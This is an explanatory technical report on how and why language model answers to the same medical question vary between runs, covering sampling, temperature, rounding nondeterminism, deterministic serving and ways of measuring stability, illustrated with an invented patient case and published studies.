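# Run-to-run variability of language model output in high-stakes use, with medicine as the main case

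## What counts as a different answer to the same case

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, how to continue whatever text a user supplies. Patients and clinicians both ask medical questions of chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on these models. The same model can give different answers to the same question. A *run* is one complete answer to a given input, and *run-to-run variability* means the differences between runs when the input, the model and its settings stay the same. Many of these differences are harmless because the answers lead the reader to do the same thing in different words, but others affect whether a patient goes to hospital.

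### One message, three replies

In an invented example, a patient types this into a chatbot: "I'm 58 and three days ago I got off a twelve-hour flight. Since last night my left calf has been sore and a bit swollen. I can walk on it fine. What should I do?" The same model receives the message three times. Its first reply is "This could be a blood clot in the leg. Have a doctor look at it today." Its second is "Get the leg examined today. It is probably a strained muscle, but only an examination can settle that." Its third is "This sounds like a strained muscle. Rest the leg, and see your doctor if it is no better in a week."

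"Have a doctor look at it today" and "Get the leg examined today" differ only in wording. The explanations that come with that advice differ in meaning, because one names a clot and the other a strained muscle. A patient who reads about a clot will probably worry more and may set out sooner, but either way a doctor sees the leg that day. Advice to rest for a week instead makes a *decision-level difference*, one that changes what happens next for the patient, who now stays at home. If there is a clot in the leg, part of it can break loose during that week and lodge in the lungs.

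Similarity in meaning is a poor guide to whether two replies lead to the same decision. Two of the replies favour a strained muscle, but the first leads to a doctor's visit and the second to staying at home. The reply about a clot disagrees with the first of these about the likely cause, yet it also leads to a doctor's visit. Someone who compared the replies only by how alike they sound could easily rate the two strained-muscle replies as more consistent than the two that lead to the same visit.

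Anyone measuring variability has to decide in advance which differences count, and the choice can change the result considerably. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents, which are models that act through software, in this case by placing orders in a test copy of a patient record system. Two runs might send the same referral code but label it "Orthopaedic surgical referral" in one and "Orthopedic surgery referral" in the other. The researchers counted these as the same order. Under this rule, one small model, at a setting with very little randomness, showed no differences in clinical content between runs on any of the 21 tasks where it placed an order. If they had counted differences in labels, 10 of the 21 tasks would have differed.

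The decision itself changes more often with some systems than with others. *ALLMTS* (2026) compares several ways of using a language model for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, with ten runs on each of 50 scenarios. The least consistent method, which relied on web search, gave different urgency levels across runs for 13 scenarios. The paper's proposed method, which works through a written triage guideline, matched the reference level on all ten runs for 47 scenarios.

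### How a model produces a reply

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model uses the input and the text it has produced so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. This draw is called *sampling*, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the more likely tokens. In *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility of large language models*, Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) identify sampling as the reason the output can vary when the prompt, model and settings stay the same.

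Suppose a reply about the calf has reached the words "This sounds like a", and the model now gives "strained" a probability of 60% and "blood" a probability of 30%. About six runs in ten will go on to a strained muscle and three in ten to a blood clot. Since every later token depends on the earlier ones, the advice in each run will tend to fit whichever cause came up.

Most draws matter much less. Shyr and colleagues give the example of "The diagnosis is meningitis" and "Diagnosis is meningitis", which differ from the first token but give the same diagnosis. They add that even when two sentences look almost identical, one run may have given meningitis a high probability while the other gave several diagnoses nearly equal probabilities. When the probabilities are that close, agreement between two runs is partly luck, and another run may well name a different disease.

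### Repeatability and reproducibility

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines two relevant terms in a January 2025 draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. *Repeatability* is "the closeness of agreement of repeated measurements taken under the same conditions". *Reproducibility* is the closeness of agreement when the conditions differ in ways the testers specified beforehand. The agency had physical measurement in mind, and its example is a device placed on a patient's body to pick up a signal. Having the same operator measure the same patient again with the same device tests repeatability. Having other operators do so with other devices tests reproducibility. The guidance is not yet final, but *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027.

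Shyr and colleagues applied the definitions to language models. To test repeatability, they gave a model the same case, prompt and settings 100 times and compared the responses. To test reproducibility, they kept the case, model and settings the same but used five prompts, fixed in advance, that asked for different styles of diagnostic reasoning. For the sore calf, a repeatability test would send the message many times under one instruction, while a reproducibility test would send it under several. One instruction might ask the model to list the possible diagnoses first, and another might ask it to estimate how probable each one is.

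Comparisons of models with doctors can easily confuse repeatability with reproducibility. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) put each clinical case to twelve models ten times and scored the spread of their decisions by entropy, which is 0 when every decision is the same and 1 when they split evenly between two options. Eleven of the twelve models had a median of 0, so each of them made the same decision all ten times on at least half of the cases. The median for a panel of physicians was 0.855. The models' score measures repeatability because it compares each model with itself, while the physicians' score compares different people and so is closer to reproducibility, with doctors in the place of operators. Neither score measures how often one physician would decide differently on a second reading of the same case, so the gap between them does not show that the models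 are more consistent than an individual physician.

Authors do not agree on the vocabulary. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a paper on finding details in clinical notes that could identify a patient, reports five trials with identical prompts and settings under the heading "Reproducibility", although by the FDA's definition the trials tested repeatability. The FDA has also used the word loosely. Its *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion paper for an advisory committee, describes older kinds of AI model as "generally considered reproducible", apparently meaning that the same input produces the same output. From here on, this report uses "reproducibility" as the 2025 draft does and "repeatability" for agreement between identical reruns, even where a cited study uses a different term.

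### Accuracy, rephrasing and drift

Accuracy is agreement with the truth, or with the best available substitute for it. A model that told the passenger with the sore calf to rest for a week on all of a hundred runs would be perfectly repeatable, but it would leave a possible clot unexamined every time. According to the FDA's guidance, a precision study (its term for a test of repeatability or reproducibility) does not measure the patient's true condition. Shyr and colleagues found no correlation between diagnostic accuracy and either repeatability or reproducibility, so in practice one property can't simply stand in for the other, and any claim that a stable answer is also safer needs a separate argument.

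Sensitivity to rephrasing is how much a model's answer changes when the text of the case changes. The passenger might have written "my calf is absolutely killing me, I'm freaking out", with the same flight, swelling and timing. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such rewrites by changing the tone of patient descriptions or the patient's gender. They compared five models with physicians on whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, and needed a test or referral. On the original texts, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, made the right decision 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the physicians. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points when the tone became more colourful.

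A rewrite may change the case by accident, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after the rewrite. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average across the rewrites, and Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, lost 13.0, while the physicians gained 0.8. Some of the physicians' steadiness comes from selecting cases this way. The researchers also ran each model three times on every version of every case and took the majority answer, which removes part of the run-to-run variability from the comparison. With one run per version, a changed answer could have come from the new wording or from a new run.

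The line between reproducibility and sensitivity to rephrasing is partly a convention. A tester who wrote the rewordings in advance could fairly call this a reproducibility test, and the FDA allows a precision study to include changes to the input, such as a rotated image or different lighting. It is clearer to use "reproducibility" for how consistent the answers are when someone runs the model differently on an unchanged case, and "sensitivity to rephrasing" for how much they change when the case is reworded.

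*Drift* is change in a system's behaviour over time, for example after a model update. Suppose a hospital tests a triage assistant in March, and on every run it answers the calf message with advice to see a doctor that day. In June the supplier replaces the underlying model, and from then on every run recommends rest. A repeatability test in either month would find perfect agreement, and only a comparison between the months would reveal the change. Such replacements are to be expected. The FDA's 2024 paper notes that products of this kind may depend on models whose makers intend to change them quickly and often, and that the company selling the product usually did not build the model. The draft guidance (FDA, 2025) asks manufacturers to describe any differences between the model version they tested and the one they released. It uses "data drift" for changes in the systems that feed the device,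 such as a clinic altering its intake form, which may worsen performance even though the model is unchanged.

### What a single run cannot show

The passenger with the sore calf normally reads one reply, and can't tell from "Rest the leg" that another run would have recommended seeing a doctor the same day. A clinician who consults a model once about a patient can't see the other possible answers either. The FDA's 2024 paper accepts that makers can intend a generative product to give variable outputs for the same input. That may be reasonable for phrasing, but it is harder to defend when the variation changes the decision, because the patient's care then depends partly on a random draw.

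Tests often run each case only once, so developers, like users, see a single answer. For example, one imaginary model might give the right advice on 45 of 50 test cases every time and the wrong advice on the other five every time, while a second gives the right advice nine times in ten on each case. With one run per case, both can be expected to score 45 out of 50, and the score doesn't show how differently they fail. The developer of the consistent model can look for what the five failures have in common and warn users about similar cases. The inconsistent model has no fixed set of failures to study, and if the calf message was in the test, its developer most likely saw it pass. A second run would separate the two models. The consistent model would repeat all 50 answers, while the inconsistent one would be right on one run and wrong on the other in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases, or nine of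 the 50 on average.

Pass/fail scores can hide differences between runs in real tests too. MedAgentBench, a set of clinical tasks, scores a single attempt per task on the grounds that one incorrect action can have serious consequences. Bellibatlu and colleagues, who used these tasks, took the same premise as a reason to rerun them, since one attempt cannot show whether a wrong action will recur. They ran each task five times with identical inputs. In the condition with the most variation, an eight-billion-parameter model placed orders on 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs on all of them. On 22 of those tasks, all five runs failed, even where the orders were materially different. The models were small, and the researchers do not expect the rates to carry over to others. But a developer who had only the verdicts would have seen a consistent failure on each of those 22 tasks, and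 might have tried to correct an order that the next run would not have placed.

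## Where the variation comes from: sampling, temperature and computer arithmetic

Runs on the same case differ for two reasons. The software draws each token at random by design, and rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic vary with conditions on the server, an unintended effect. Setting the temperature to zero stops the random draw but not the rounding errors, which can change an answer on their own.

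### From scores to probabilities

At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, and a formula called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to one. For a token with score yᵢ, at temperature T, the probability is

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ/T) / [exp(y₁/T) + exp(y₂/T) + … + exp(yₙ/T)]

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. A token that scores d points above another is exp(d/T) times as probable, so halving the temperature squares this ratio.

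Suppose a triage assistant has to answer the message about the sore calf with one of three urgency levels, "today", "this week" or "home". Each level is a single token, and the model scores them 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "today" gets 7.39/11.11, or about 67%. Two runs agree if they draw the same level. The probability of that is the sum of the squared probabilities, 0.67² + 0.24² + 0.09², or about 51%, so the runs disagree about 49% of the time. Lower temperatures give these rounded figures:

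| Temperature | "today" | "this week" | "home" | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 1% | under 0.1% | 1% |

The scores are the same in every row. A lower temperature makes the model's second and third choices rarer, but it doesn't make the first choice more likely to be correct. Here the highest-scoring level happens to be the safe one. If the model had scored "home" at 2 and "today" at 0, a temperature of 0.2 would have kept 99% of such patients at home.

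A low temperature also helps much less when two scores are close. If "this week" scores 1.9 instead of 1, two runs disagree about 56% of the time at temperature 1 and about 47% of the time at 0.2. Lowering the temperature mainly reduces variation where one option already scored much higher than the others, and those cases were less worrying.

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead picks the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding.

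### Truncation and seeds

Many systems discard unlikely tokens before the draw. *Top-k* truncation keeps the k most probable tokens. *Top-p* truncation keeps tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities add up to p. Google Cloud's *adjust parameter values* gives the example of three tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities of 30%, 20% and 10%. With top-p at 0.5, only A and B stay in the draw. When both limits are set, Google Cloud applies top-k, then top-p, and then draws from the remaining tokens at the chosen temperature.

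For the three urgency levels at temperature 1, a top-k of 2 removes "home" and leaves "today" with 73% and "this week" with 27%, which lowers disagreement between runs from 49% to 39%. A top-p of 0.9 has the same effect, because the top two levels make up 91%, and a top-p of 0.6 leaves only "today". Truncation is good at removing rare, odd answers, but it does little when the two leading answers have similar probabilities. It also selects answers only by probability, so a top-k of 2 would have removed "today", the one safe answer, if that level had been the one with 9%.

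The random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a procedure that computes a sequence of numbers from a starting value called the *seed*. The numbers look random, but the same seed always produces the same sequence. A second run with the same seed and exactly the same probabilities will therefore draw the same tokens, whatever the temperature. However, rounding errors can change the probabilities slightly between runs, so using the same seed does not guarantee the same tokens.

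### How one token redirects a long answer

A written reply takes many draws, one for each token. At temperature 0.2, two runs agree on the urgency level in the example 98.66% of the time. If a reply consisted of 150 such draws, two runs would match from start to finish with a probability of 0.9866¹⁵⁰, or about 13%. Real replies mix near-certain tokens with tokens that have similarly likely alternatives, but the calculation shows why a temperature that almost fixes a single choice can still produce many different texts.

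Because later tokens build on earlier ones, an early difference between runs matters more than a late one, especially in reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Given the calf message, one chain might start with the twelve-hour flight and move on to the risk of clots, while another might start with the patient's ability to walk and move on to muscle injuries. Neither opening is a mistake, but the first makes the reply more likely to send the patient to a doctor. The runs can also converge again, since the chain about muscles may still reach the flight a few lines later.

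### Low temperatures in two medical tests

Buskila (2026), in *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, asked five small models 100 consumer health questions ten times each, for a total of 5,000 responses. Four were open models that ran on a workstation, and the fifth was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano. Buskila set the temperature to 0.2 because developers often use that value to reduce variation. For each question, Buskila measured self-agreement as the share of the ten responses that matched the most common text, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The lowest possible score is 0.10, when all ten texts differ. The models averaged between 0.11 and 0.26.

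The meaning varied much less. Buskila compared the runs with BERTScore, a program that rates how similar two texts are in meaning, and the average scores were between 0.94 and 0.97. For example, Google's Gemma 3 4B gave ten different answers when asked what afibrinogenemia is, with an average similarity of 0.98. They all described a rare inherited bleeding disorder, but one added that it often shows in infancy and another that bleeding often occurs in the joints and muscles. Buskila concludes that the models overwhelmingly paraphrased themselves.

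That conclusion probably holds for most of the runs, but the similarity scores make the models look more consistent than they are. Buskila warns that BERTScore rarely gives a low score to two texts on the same subject. When the study used it to compare the models' answers with the reference answers, every model scored about 0.85, even those that got less than half marks from an AI grader. A score of 0.94 is therefore weaker evidence of consistency than it seems. An average can also be high even if one run in ten gives contrary advice. Many of the questions asked for facts about a disease, so the study can't show how often a patient with a sore calf would get different advice about what to do.

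Multiple-choice questions make a changed decision easy to see. D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models*, used 91 questions from a self-assessment programme for specialists in children's hormone disorders. Each question had five options. The researchers ran the four best of six small medical models ten times per question at three temperatures and counted the questions on which a model chose the same option all ten times:

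| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 25 of 91 | 18 of 91 | 14 of 91 |
| Diabetica-7B | 29 of 91 | 19 of 91 | 10 of 91 |
| Diabetica-o1 | 9 of 91 | 10 of 91 | 8 of 91 |
| Meditron3-8B | 2 of 91 | 0 of 91 | 0 of 91 |

Even at temperature 0.3, the steadiest model changed its answer at least once on 62 of the 91 questions. Lowering the temperature helped two of the models considerably but made almost no difference to Diabetica-o1. At temperature 1.0, Meditron3-8B's most common result on 71 questions was no usable answer. Consistent answers were also often wrong. Diabetica-7B never changed its answer on 29 questions, and it was wrong on 16 of them.

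With greedy decoding, these models answered only 30% to 35% of the questions correctly, when guessing would give 20%. On questions this hard, a model is likely to give several options similar scores, and that is when a low temperature reduces variation least. A stronger model or an easier exam would probably show fewer changes. The result is still hard to reconcile with Buskila's, and the most likely explanation is the difference in task. An explanation of a disease can vary in many harmless ways, but any change in a choice between treatments means a different treatment.

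### Why greedy decoding still varies

Even with greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling, the same input often gives different outputs. This happens because computers round when they add, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result.

Computers store most numbers in *floating-point* form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. As a result, the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1000 and rounds 1008 to 1010. Many systems run language models in BF16, a 16-bit number format with similar precision, equivalent to between two and three decimal digits.

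A model's scores come from a huge number of such sums, which a graphics processor (GPU) carries out in parallel. The order of the additions depends partly on how busy the server is. To use the hardware well, a server processes several users' requests together as a *batch*, and its software divides up the work according to the batch's size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding four numbers, a, b, c and d, on a chip with two processing units. If only one request is waiting, the software gives each unit half of the sum and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If four requests are waiting, there is enough work to give each unit whole sums, so a single unit computes ((a + b) + c) + d. The two results can differ in their last digits.

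The calculations that produce a reply are deterministic as long as the whole batch is the same, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab. When the company's researchers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, they got exactly the same result every time. The article disputes earlier accounts such as *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which wrote that the order of addition depends on how the GPU schedules its parallel threads. That would make the order depend on which thread finishes first. A user controls only one request in the batch, so someone who asks about a sore calf at a busy hour and again at night sends the same message into batches of different sizes. No information passes from one user's request to another's, but the number of other requests can affect the reply.

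A difference in the last digit matters only where two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. Yuan and colleagues give an example from a reasoning model's output. On one hardware configuration, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding chose the more probable token each time, and the texts diverged from there. Reasoning models have many such near-ties, and a long chain of reasoning gives rounding errors many chances to change the chosen token.

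Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times, so at least 92% of pairs of runs differed. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 runs. At the next token, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, and most of the divergence between runs came later in the text. The experiment did not measure how often the differences would mislead a reader.

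The remedy was to rewrite the programs that do the arithmetic (known as *kernels*) so that they add in the same order for every batch size, a property called *batch invariance*. With the new kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical, but they were slower to produce. In a separate test on a smaller model, the ordinary software produced 1,000 short replies in 26 seconds, while the first deterministic version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42.

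### How far greedy answers differ

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured the effect on hosted services, where the model runs on a provider's computers. They gave five models eight multiple-choice tasks, ten times each, at temperature zero with a fixed seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs. When the prompt included a few worked examples, GPT-4o gave the same answer on all ten runs for 99.6% of questions about following directions, but for only 50% of questions in college mathematics. It answered 88% of the mathematics questions correctly on at least one run, but only 44% on all ten. The full text of its response to a mathematics question was never the same on all ten runs.

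Runs agreed less when outputs were longer, as one would expect if each extra token is another chance for runs to diverge. Atil and colleagues couldn't see inside the providers' servers, so they could only guess at the cause. But when they ran one of the models, Llama-3-8B, on their own GPUs without the usual techniques for speeding up service, its output was the same every time, which fits Thinking Machines Lab's later explanation. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and the tasks weren't medical, so the percentages are weak evidence of how much a current triage assistant would vary. Still, the results show that temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical output. The five trials in the paper on finding identifying details in clinical notes used temperature zero, so any differences between them came from the computation rather than from a random draw.

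Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 computing configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and three batch sizes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, was the least stable. On a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations, or nearly three problems. The length of its answers had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, the figures were 1.71 points and 211 tokens. Part of the gap in length comes from the token limits, which were 32,768 per answer for the reasoning models and only 2,048 for the others.

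These figures are for BF16. When Yuan and colleagues repeated the tests in FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven decimal digits, the differences almost disappeared. On a larger set of mathematics problems, more than 90% of the reasoning model's answers differed between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Only the number format had changed, which is strong evidence that rounding is the cause. But FP32 takes twice the memory and twice the time. The researchers' compromise, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It kept the share of differing answers below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32. Their paper, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, appeared at NeurIPS 2025.

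The benefit of FP32 was less clear with sampling on. At temperature 0.7, average scores usually varied more across configurations with BF16 than with FP32, but there were exceptions. For the same reasoning model, scores averaged over 64 runs per problem varied more with FP32 (0.74 points) than with BF16 (0.37). Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of problems and to chance in the sampling. If so, random draws can easily hide the effect of rounding once the temperature is well above zero.

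D'Amario and colleagues found a similar effect in medicine. They put their 91 questions to four models with greedy decoding on two computers, which had different versions (11.8 and 12.8) of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs. The share of questions with the same answer on both computers ranged from 75% for Diabetica-7B to 45% for Meditron3-8B. Meditron3-8B's answer changed on 50 questions, but its total of correct answers changed by only one because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. A hospital that checked only accuracy after a software upgrade would have missed these changes.

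The researchers attribute this effect to the CUDA version, but the two computers also had different GPUs, an L40S and an RTX 5090, so the test can't separate the effect of software from that of hardware. In the FDA's terms, the test measures reproducibility, as does the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, while Atil and colleagues tested repeatability as a customer experiences it. With a hosted model, a test of repeatability may also measure reproducibility, since the provider may move a request to different hardware without telling anyone.

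### What users of leading models can still set

Advice to "use temperature zero" assumes that the user can set the temperature. With the leading hosted models, that is often no longer true.

Google has withdrawn the temperature, top-k and top-p settings from Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and every later Gemini release. The service currently ignores these settings, but future generations of models will return an error. Ignoring them is arguably more dangerous, because a developer who sets the temperature to zero on Gemini 3.6 Flash gets a normal reply and may wrongly assume that the model used greedy decoding. For more consistent output, Google recommends writing explicit rules into the system instruction, the standing text that a developer places before every user's message. Clear rules may well make the right answer more likely relative to the others, but the model still samples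 its output at random.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values cause an error. Developers also can't switch off these models' reasoning feature, although the model determines when and how much it reasons. OpenAI's restrictions vary by model. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's forum, a developer posted an error message stating that the model accepts only the default temperature of 1. According to a table in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, OpenAI's reasoning models generally allow no sampling settings, but GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when reasoning effort is set to "none". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists efforts from "low" to "max" but not "none", so if the same rule applies, users can't set that model's temperature. The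 Chinese developer Moonshot AI fixes temperature and top-p on its hosted kimi-k2.6.

Where a provider accepts a seed, fixing it may not make the output identical from run to run. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* says that with a fixed seed the model "makes a best effort" to give the same response to repeated requests, but that "deterministic output isn't guaranteed". Changing the model or another setting can also change the response, even with the same seed. Because a seed does not guarantee identical output, Buskila did not claim that GPT-4.1-nano was deterministic.

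Much of the medical evidence on temperature is therefore about a setting that users of the newest hosted models don't have. It still applies to open models that a hospital runs on its own computers, as Buskila and D'Amario and colleagues did with small models. The hospital can then choose the temperature, seed and number format, and decide when to upgrade.

### Deterministic serving

Engineers can now make a model server return exactly the same output every time, and most recent work is about reducing how much this slows the server. In tests on three large models, Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels cut the number of tokens a server could produce per second by up to 74%, a much larger drop than in Thinking Machines Lab's small test. The slowdown may not matter to a hospital with a few hundred requests a day, but a service with millions of users could need to buy several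 times as many GPUs.

CoRun, Zhao and colleagues' system, keeps the fast ordinary kernels and fixes the batch size instead. It processes each prompt on its own, so other users' requests can't affect that stage. While the model writes its replies, CoRun fills empty places in the batch with dummy entries, which keeps the batch size constant and most of the sums in the same order. It also ties the random number generator to each request, so it can repeat sampled replies from their seed as well as greedy replies. Throughput was 15% to 324% higher than with batch-invariant kernels. In one example, a text-generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary software, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun, so CoRun still took about two-thirds longer than ordinary software.

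*LLM-42* (2026) adapts speculative decoding, a technique in which the software drafts several tokens quickly and then verifies them. Only requests that need determinism incur the overhead. A hospital could request determinism when a model assigns an urgency level but not when it drafts a letter.

CoRun's guarantee covers different batches and arrival times on one fixed set-up, but not different GPUs, kernel versions or number formats. It would therefore not have prevented the changed answers that D'Amario and colleagues saw between their two computers. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) addresses part of that problem with a system called ReproFuse. It combines batch-invariant kernels with a single type of arithmetic operation whose rounding follows an international standard, so that GPUs of different designs produce results identical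 to the last bit.

### What an exact repeat is good for

Suppose the passenger with the sore calf was told to rest, and a clot reached the lungs four days later. An investigator wants to know why the assistant gave that advice. If a rerun on an ordinary server says "see a doctor today", the reply may have changed by chance, so the rerun doesn't explain the original advice. On a deterministic server, the investigator can reproduce the original reply token by token, then change one thing, such as a line in the system instruction, and know that any difference in the reply comes from that change.

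To replay a reply exactly, the hospital must have saved the full input, the exact model version, the settings, the seed and details of the hardware and software. It also needs access to the model, which the provider may have retired. Storing a copy of the reply is easier and is enough to prove what the patient read. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl argue in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) that records can make an outcome traceable without an exact replay if they show what the model started from, which steps it took and why the system accepted the result. They write about software development, where a test can reject a bad result before anyone uses it. A patient who reads advice at home has no such check, so there the records help only afterwards.

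Repeating a run exactly does not show what answers other draws would have given. In the urgency example at temperature 1, about 67 seeds in 100 lead to "today", 24 to "this week" and 9 to "home". A developer who fixes one of the 67 and reruns the test a thousand times will see "today" every time, although the model's probabilities for the three answers have not changed. The fixed seed also does not protect the next patient with the same symptoms. A message with a few different words produces slightly different probabilities and may use up the random numbers at a different pace, so the same seed can give that patient "home".

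Greedy decoding also hides the spread of possible answers, even though it uses no seed. If two answers have probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%, it returns the more likely one every time, and the reply doesn't show how close the other was. To measure the spread, a tester has to sample with varying seeds and save the seed for each run. Each answer can then be replayed, and the full set shows how often the model would have sent the patient home.

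## How stability is measured

Suppose a tester sends the message about the sore calf to a model 100 times and saves every reply. To measure the model's stability, the tester must choose what to compare: the exact text, the answer inside it, its meaning, the probabilities behind it, or the action it leads to. The same replies can look very stable on one comparison and very unstable on another.

### Exact text

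The strictest comparison checks whether replies match character for character. Atil and colleagues measure this with TARr@N, the "total agreement rate" for raw output, which is the percentage of questions on which all N runs return identical text. Buskila used a slightly looser test that ignored capitals and punctuation, and still found that the number of distinct texts was between 76% and 99% of the number of runs.

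Exact matching needs no judgement. It is the right way to test whether a server is deterministic, and it is also useful when another program reads the output and may fail on an unexpected format. It is a very poor measure of whether the patient's care would change, because it counts a change of wording as much as a change of advice.

### The extracted answer

Atil and colleagues also report TARa@N, which compares only the answer a program extracts from each reply, so "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" count as a match. This rate can be much higher than the rate for identical text. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer on all ten runs for 95.2% of questions about joke versions of band and film names, but gave identical text for none of the questions. On professional accounting questions, the rates were 66.7% for the answer and 4.6% for the text.

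Measured stability depends on the program that extracts the answers. Atil and colleagues warn that their program contains many hard-coded rules, and if a rule fails on an unusual format, an unchanged answer can be counted as changed.

Measured stability also depends on how finely the tester divides the answers. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, GPT-5-mini rated published studies for risk of bias five times each. All five ratings were identical in 62% of 1,019 assessments, but in 90% they pointed in the same direction. Likewise, answers about the sore calf would vary more across five levels of urgency than between seeing a doctor and staying at home.

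Extracting only the answer also discards the reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compared six models in pairs on clinical decisions. Two models gave the same answer 81% of the time on average, but they shared only about 9% of the clinical concepts that either one cited. Runs of a single model could also reach the same answer through different reasoning. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore compares reasoning claim by claim across the runs that gave the most common answer.

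### Similarity of meaning

When replies are free text with no single answer to extract, researchers often compare their meaning. Shyr and colleagues did this in the largest repeated-run study covered here. They gave three models 518 questions from the US medical licensing exam and 90 real cases from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a programme for patients whose earlier doctors could not identify their illnesses. The models were ChatGPT-4, the smaller ChatGPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2-1B, a very small open model from Meta. Each model answered every question and case 100 times under each of five prompts, at a temperature of 0.5 and a top-k of 30, for a total of 912,000 responses.

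An embedding model then converted each response into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. If each list is an arrow in a space of many dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures their similarity. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For R runs with embeddings e₁ to e_R, the study first averages the cosine over every pair of runs:

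S̄ = [2 / (R(R − 1))] × Σ cos(eᵣ, eₛ), summed over all pairs with r < s

It then rescales the average so that it lies between 0 and 1:

semantic repeatability = (S̄ + 1) / 2

With 100 runs, the sum covers 4,950 pairs.

A useful measure would give "send to hospital" and "do not send to hospital" a low score, but embedding models tend to give such pairs a high one because the sentences share a subject and most of their words. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested nine embedding models on the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Eight scored it as closer to its own negation than to a paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two equally. The model bge-base gave the paraphrase 0.88 and the negation 0.96, which become 0.94 and 0.98 on the rescaled measure. If models scored the hospital sentences the same way, two runs that contradicted each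 other would look more repeatable than two that agreed in different words.

The failure is common but not universal. On a larger set of sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the embeddings placed the paraphrase closer than the negation 77% of the time. Cao did not test MedEmbed-Large, the model that Shyr and colleagues used, and its training on clinical text may have helped. But Shyr and colleagues deleted filler words, such as "an" and "the", before calculating the scores. Many standard lists of these words include "do", "not" and "to". With such a list, both instructions become "send hospital" and get the maximum score of 1.

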